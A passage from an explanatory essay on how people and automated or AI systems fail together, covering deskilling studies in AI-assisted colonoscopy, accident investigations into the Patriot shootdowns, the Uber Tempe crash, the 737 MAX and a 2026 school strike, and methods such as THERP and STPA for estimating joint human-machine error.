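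When doctors rarely use the device, even a large effect can barely show in the overall figures. If the patients they examine with it would normally account for 5% of a practice's new heart failure diagnoses, doubling detection among them would raise the practice's total by only 5%. The doubling itself may be an overestimate, since doctors probably used the device more on patients they already suspected of having heart trouble.

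This is the simplest form of disuse, and a test of the device's accuracy would not reveal it. When the doctor doesn't use the device, the joint error rate is the same as the doctor's own.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that regular use of automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. The operators' skills fade without practice, but they may need more skill than usual when they take over, because a situation the machine cannot handle is likely to be harder. Bainbridge also warned that people who learned the job by hand could keep early automated systems safe, but their successors would lack that experience.

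Colonoscopy offers a way to test this argument. A doctor, called an endoscopist, uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw boxes on the screen around areas that look suspicious. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage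 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

Zhou's main objection is that the earlier and later patients may have differed. The later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Some known differences cannot explain the drop, though. For example, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because adenomas are more common in men.

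The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. Their skills may have declined, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may have lost no skill.

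If the loss was real, it would affect other trials too. In the later examinations alone, AI would appear to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar loss may explain some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. The same problem could apply to MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, the trial would have overstated AI's benefit, though nobody has shown that this happened.

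Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

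| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain in the last row almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals, some of whom performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

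Both results could still be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI for other patients during the same period, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less thoroughly while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is removed. In one experiment they cite, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. That would be a change of habit, which is easier to reverse than the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

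*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found that detection without AI did not decline. The study covered three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even without AI. But doctors in the Japanese and Norwegian studies gained experience over time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

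Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the endoscopist still performs the whole examination and the AI helps only with the search. Trainees may be at greater risk, since they could come to depend on the boxes before learning to search without them. The trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* do not show whether this happens, because none of them tested doctors afterwards without AI.

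Even a partial loss of skill would increase joint error. Suppose the AI misses 20% of patients with an adenoma and the doctor independently misses 30%, so both miss 6%. If the doctor's rate rises to 45%, both miss 9%, which is 50% more, although the AI is as good as before. On a day when the AI is out of service, the doctor would miss 45% instead of 30%.

### New misses behind a better average

In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one close to becoming cancer. A higher rate therefore does not show that doctors are finding the growths that matter most. In one trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

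*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors in the study found significantly more large adenomas without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate they did with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths and cause them to miss dangerous ones.

This explanation is possible but probably not the main one. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics instead of assigning them at random, so the rooms without AI may have had more patients with cancer. It also seems unlikely that a few boxes on a screen made doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers. In 22 randomised trials with more than 19,000 patients, doctors found advanced growths more often with AI (12.7% of examinations) than without it (11.5%), according to Zhou. Still, the letter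 is right that the overall detection rate could rise while detection of the most dangerous growths fell, so researchers need to report the two separately.

In MASAI, the AI group had fewer interval cancers (those that appeared after screening) that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). These numbers are too small to prove an improvement, but there is no sign that the AI group's interval cancers were more dangerous.

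The interval cancer counts also do not show whether the two procedures missed the same cancers. The fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 could mean that AI-supported screening caught 11 more and missed no new ones. It could equally mean that AI-supported screening caught 31 that two radiologists would have missed, and missed 20 that they would have caught. Each woman went through only one procedure, so the trial cannot show which happened.

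New misses are most likely among the examinations with low scores. Two radiologists would have read each of these under the standard procedure. In MASAI, one radiologist read them without marks from the AI, knowing that it had rated them low-risk, and found one cancer in about every 5,000 examinations. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, as two vision researchers quoted by Gommers point out.

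## Accident investigations

Accident investigators start from a single accident and work backwards through recordings, wreckage and interviews to find out what failed, in what order, and what each person knew at the time. This often lets them tell whether a person's mistake resulted from the machine's mistake or had a separate cause. Clinical trials count errors but seldom show how a particular error happened.

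Accident investigations cannot show how often a person supervising a machine prevents an accident. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the person supervising it corrects 990. Investigators will study the ten resulting accidents, and in each one the supervisor failed to correct the machine. If the supervisor had corrected only 100 errors, the same would be true of all 900 accidents. The report on any single accident would therefore look much the same whether the supervisor was excellent or nearly useless.

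### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects and can fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The computer applied rules written by engineers, so these accidents are evidence about how people handle a machine's mistakes, but not about how often modern AI makes them.

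The first missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. Its classification rules were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

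Friendly aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which automatically replies to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's equipment did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The computer classified the aircraft as hostile partly because it received no reply, so the missing reply could not also serve as an independent check on that classification. A crew member who took it as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice, like the radiologists who treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

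The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. An American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

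Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was launched. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

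A news story in the AI Incident Database gives the official American summary, which differs on one point. In that version, the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and headquarters then made the same mistake. In Hawley's account, the officer misunderstood what the machine would do with an order, rather than accepting or rejecting its advice in the usual sense. Experiments that only ask people to accept or reject a recommendation do not test for this kind of error.

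The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed to a mismatch between the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited heavy missile attacks, and the conditions in Iraq. Crews there engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Trusting the computer without question is much more dangerous when aircraft far outnumber missiles than during a mass attack, even if the computer distinguishes the two equally well.

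Speed and trust also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused any damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the extra check would have done.

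### An Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driven by Uber's automated system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

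| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
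| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of that class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown someone moving steadily across the road. The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

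Even then the system did not brake hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed the system to hold off for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system was to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. It could not prevent this one, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

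Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to below 10 mph in the other three.

All of this left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it.

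The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which suggests that her failure was linked to the machine's, even though her phone had nothing to do with the system's confusion about Herzberg. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On her first lap that night, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which nobody could safely do while steering. Poor visibility does not explain the link, because investigators found that the street lighting was good enough and the view clear, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

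The system could make the operator a weaker safeguard without causing her lapse at that particular moment. Multiplying the system's failure rate by an ordinary driver's miss rate would have been the wrong way to estimate the risk, because watching a car that rarely needs help is a different job from driving. However, the NTSB inferred complacency from general research on automation, and the recordings cannot show whether this operator would also have watched television at the wheel of an ordinary car.

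Uber had removed another check on her attention about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the video. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

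### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Like the Patriot shootdowns, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional automation. A system called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS shortly after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

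The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing expected pilots to do. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" against it. Boeing therefore classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are for the rest of the design.

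Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react. It moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

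The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but then failed to fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the plane level. They then appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

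The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight survived the same fault. The sensor was wrong by about the same amount, and the same kinds of alerts appeared. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned the motor off. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and completed the flight by trimming the plane manually. Recovery was therefore possible, but even this crew did not respond in the way Boeing had assumed.

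In terms of the sequential model described earlier, Boeing needed to know how likely pilots were to fail when the machine was wrong. It estimated this from easier cases, in which the stabiliser moved but the other instruments worked normally. The sensor fault both made the machine act wrongly and made its mistake harder to diagnose, so treating the pilots as a separate layer of protection overstated their effectiveness.

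The NTSB's report relies on preliminary accounts of both crashes. According to an NTSB press release, the agency's chairman stressed that the report does not analyse the pilots' actions. It therefore cannot show how much of the difference between the three crews was due to training, experience or luck.

### A school in Minab, 2026

Much less is known about the most recent of the four cases, the only one in which a system may have been running a modern language model. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

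Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

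The pace of the strikes alone does not show that people had too little time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work on targets at once, and some may have reviewed this one long before the attack. Old intelligence could also have misled both a person and a machine, so their agreement would not have confirmed that the target was correct. Investigators would need to establish what the system recommended, what the reviewers saw and whether anyone checked the building against a newer source.

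### Information, time and cause

| | What the person could see | Time to act | Did the machine's failure cause the person's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A missile symbol and no friendly signal | About a minute | Largely, since the crew had little other information |
| F/A-18 | A false missile track | Not stated, but probably short | Partly, since the officer also misunderstood the launch mode |
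| Tempe | The pedestrian herself, in clear view | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver | Not directly, but the system's usual reliability probably made the operator less attentive |
| 737 MAX | Several alerts and conflicting instruments | Minutes on the Lion Air flight | Largely, since one faulty sensor affected both |
| Minab | Not public | Not public | Not established |

More time would probably have saved the Tornado. Time alone was not enough for the 737 pilots, who needed to know that several alerts had a single cause. The NTSB recommended systems that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The Tempe operator had the best information of anyone in the table, since she only had to look through the windscreen. A clearer display would not have helped her unless something had also made her look up.

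In three of these cases, the machine's designers may have overestimated what the person knew, and in Tempe they overestimated how much attention the person would pay. Requiring a human to make or approve the final decision does not address either problem.

### Missing successes and hindsight

The Patriot's record looks much more dangerous when friendly fire is measured per engagement than per flight or per radar observation. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. Ding's third incident was an American F-16 firing on a Patriot battery, so it was not a mistake by the Patriot or its crew. Two shootdowns in all 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly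 aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation would be lower still.

These figures do not measure how well the crews corrected the computer. That would require knowing how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but these cannot be used to calculate a rate.

The 737 MAX investigations include a rare record of a crew recovering from a sensor fault. Investigators examined that Lion Air flight only because the same plane crashed on its next one. If engineers had fixed the sensor between the two flights, the recovery might have left little more than an entry in a maintenance log. The one recovery among three known flights is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often pilots would recover from this fault.

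Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a decision. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown, because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Once investigators know that a track was false, the signs that it was false stand out, but the officer had to pick them out among everything else on the screen. The visibility test in Tempe has a similar weakness. A police officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but knew that someone would be there. The NTSB sensibly used a much shorter distance to estimate what an attentive driver could have done.

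Warnings written before an accident are better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automation in air defence. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Even this evidence is selective, since people rarely go back to old warnings about disasters that never happened.

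Ding argues that military investigation boards tend to avoid examining the design process because their members do not want to implicate senior officials who bought the system. One of Ding's examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data, but the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. The 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Yet an RCA engineer told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, the crew had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle.

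An interview given decades later may also be shaped by hindsight, and a rate display would not necessarily have prevented the shootdown. But a list of causes that covers only the people in the room will overstate the role of human error. The British inquiry into the Tornado did better because it also examined the computer's rules, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes.

### Who takes the blame

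Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a system fails, the public and the media often blame the nearest person, who only partly controlled it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A newspaper column on Memex applies the idea to the Uber operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies it to airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for a plane even while software controls it.

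The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits the argument fairly well. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, Reuters, 2023). But blame does not always fall on the last person in the chain. The American investigation cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado of breaking any rules. In the 737 MAX case, the NTSB criticized Boeing's assumptions and the guidance behind them.

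There is also a good case for holding some operators responsible. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, and her main task was to watch the road. The Arizona State Law Journal questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would have had seconds to respond, and she had chosen to put on a television show. If complacency always excused an operator, companies could not rely on anyone to do the job. Holding her responsible does not excuse Uber. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

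The argument that punishment will make other operators more careful is weaker. In the flight simulations described earlier, making pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors. People may also lose concentration without deciding to, and the threat of prosecution can do little to prevent that. A camera that detects when the driver looks away can respond before a crash, while prosecution comes only afterward.

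How much blame an operator deserves depends partly on whether other trained people would have done the same. The Patriot crews acted as the Army had taught them to, so other crews would probably have acted similarly. For the Tempe crash, the best evidence would be video of other operators on the thousands of trips that ended safely. If most of them watched the road, the operator's conduct was unusual, but if many looked at their phones, Uber's safeguard depended on attention that ordinary people could not sustain. Uber could have learned this from its own cameras before the fatal crash.

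## What testing and safety arguments can show about the pair

A hospital or regulator has to judge whether a person and an AI system are safe enough together before any joint error does harm. The most direct evidence is a long run of test decisions without a serious error.

Suppose the pair makes a serious error with probability p on each decision, independently of the others. The chance of making n decisions without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n error-free decisions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in at most 1 in 10,000 decisions, a hospital needs about 30,000 error-free decisions, each made by a person using the system. At ten minutes per case, about the time physicians took in the study by Everett and colleagues, that is 5,000 hours of doctors' time. If one serious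 error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 decisions.

A good pair can fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 decisions.

A clean result also applies only to cases and people like those in the test. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, the 30,000 cases include about 30 such patients. A clean record on those 30 shows only that the pair's error rate for them is below about 10%. And if three doctors make all 30,000 decisions, the test gives little evidence about a fourth doctor who trusts the system more.

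### Error rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take for aircraft. If flight-control software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it can fail only about once in ten billion hours. At that rate, engineers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

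Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, and assumed that its failure rate would keep falling at the same pace. On that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. Their rule of thumb was that when the only thing known about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failure.

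Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. A medical AI on its own is a little like this, since it can work through years of stored cases in days, but engineers can't test the pair that quickly because they can't speed up the doctor.

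These limits matter much less for common errors. Three hundred clean decisions are enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100, and many of the joint error rates measured in medicine are higher than that. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

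### The shortcut of multiplying

A developer might try to avoid most of these trials by testing the person and the machine separately. Three hundred error-free decisions by people show an error rate of at most 1 in 100, and 3,000 error-free outputs show a machine error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000 after only 3,300 trials, whereas testing the pair directly to that level would take 300,000.

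As the reliability models showed, multiplying is valid only if the covariance is zero. Suppose that a tenth of the machine's failures also defeat the person, perhaps because the same blurred image misleads both, and that the person fails on 1% of the rest:

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

The pair then fails about once in 9,000 cases, 11 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one cause makes two safeguards fail that were supposed to be separate.

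Finding out how often people miss the machine's failures requires watching them deal with those failures. If people catch 30 failures out of 30, the 3/n rule shows with 95% confidence that they miss at most a tenth. If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases, multiplying its failure rate by the share people miss gives a failure rate for the pair of at most 1 in 10,000. But the machine needs about 30,000 cases to produce 30 failures. If a person takes part in every case, this method takes as many decisions as testing the pair directly to 1 in 10,000.

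Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle in software that takes a majority vote among three separately written versions. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

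Inserting known errors into doctors' ordinary work, as Neely suggests, would be cheaper. A hospital could collect 30 real failures by running the AI alone on stored cases. This mostly uses computer time, although experts still have to identify the failures.

### How much credit engineers give a human check

Nuclear engineers have rules for estimating how often one human error leads to another. The best known come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first published in draft in 1980 as handbook NUREG/CR-1278.

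In one of the handbook's examples, a technician checks the settings of three safety instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician sets up the equipment wrongly, which happens 1% of the time, all three instruments seem to need adjusting. The handbook assumes that the technician becomes suspicious at the second instrument 90% of the time and otherwise adjusts all three wrongly. The chance of all three being adjusted wrongly is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Treating the three as independent 1% errors would give 1 in 1,000,000.

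THERP has five levels of dependence for ordinary cases. In the table, k is the chance that the second action fails when considered on its own. The formulas come from the final 1983 edition, as given in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). The last column applies the formulas by analogy to a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases and a person who fails once in 100.

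| Dependence | Chance that the second action fails if the first did | With k = 1% | Person and machine both fail (analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 6,600 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 51% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The handbook works through three tasks with individual error rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Dependence is low between the first two and high between the last two. If the first task fails, the second fails with a probability of (1 + 19 × 0.003) / 20 = 0.05285. If the second fails, the third fails with a probability of (1 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.5025. The probability that all three fail is 0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025, or about 1 in 38,000. If the tasks were independent, it would be 1 in 67 million, which the handbook calls unbelievably low for most human activities.

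Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Under the handbook's guidance, they should assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or place, and when two people have similar training and status. Its example is someone checking their own tax return. Adding up a column the same way again gives high dependence, while adding it from bottom to top gives low dependence. After a day's wait, the arithmetic may be effectively independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way again. By analogy, a doctor who judges an ambiguous scan before seeing the AI's advice may still misread it the same way the AI does.

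The formulas have a weak basis. According to Yang and Park, the original authors documented no technical basis for the values behind the levels and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence using student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where THERP's low, moderate and high levels are 5%, 14% and 50%.

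Those estimates are probably too high. Each comes from only one or two joint failures, and the calculation assumes that a student would fail any step 0.1% of the time without dependence. Students failed one of the steps in a third of trials, although earlier errors may have caused some of these failures. Using that rate instead of 0.1% would reduce the estimated dependence for one pair from 53% to about 30%.

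The NRC published another dependence model in 2021, based on how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next. This approach suits AI advice well because a wrong recommendation changes what the doctor sees before deciding.

Chemical plants and refineries use a simpler safeguard, a limit on how much risk reduction designers can credit to a human response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim one in 100, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a low-integrity safeguard if together they reduce risk by a factor of up to ten. Anyone who claims more has to meet the stricter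 standard for safety instrumented systems. Slides from HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) describe a similar limit for a plant's basic control system, including its operators' actions. As a layer of protection, it can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten.

If a hospital applied this cap, again by analogy, it could claim a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at best for a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases and a doctor who checks it. Even that may be too optimistic, because a doctor gets no alarm when the AI is wrong. A plant operator has an alarm that signals trouble and, under the guidance for safety-related alarms, a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same.

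To reduce risk by a factor of ten, people would have to catch 90% of the machine's errors. People in the experiments described earlier fell far short of this. The students in Skitka and colleagues' cockpit study reduced risk by factors of about 2.4 for unannounced events and 1.5 for wrong instructions, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study reduced it by a factor of about 1.8. Clinicians at work may do better or worse, but a developer who wants to claim a factor of ten should have to measure it.

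### Accidents in which every part works

All these calculations treat the person and the machine as parts that either work or fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many connections and so little slack between steps that ordinary events will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe, for example, worked as its engineers intended.

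Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts AI with hardware. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, so engineers can measure how often a part fails. Software fails because of how people designed it, and AI is more difficult still because its developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf recommends analysing the whole system with methods such as Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and defining the exact conditions in which people may use the system.

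In STPA, analysts check each action that controls a hazard for four ways it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. The next table shows this analysis for an invented example in which an AI recommends doses of a blood thinner and a doctor prescribes them. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys are failing can bleed to death on a normal dose.

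| Unsafe decision | How it could happen with every part working | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives a full dose to a patient with failing kidneys | The AI uses yesterday's blood test, the latest on record. The doctor assumes it has today's, which arrives an hour later. | Show the date of each test, and recalculate when a new result arrives |
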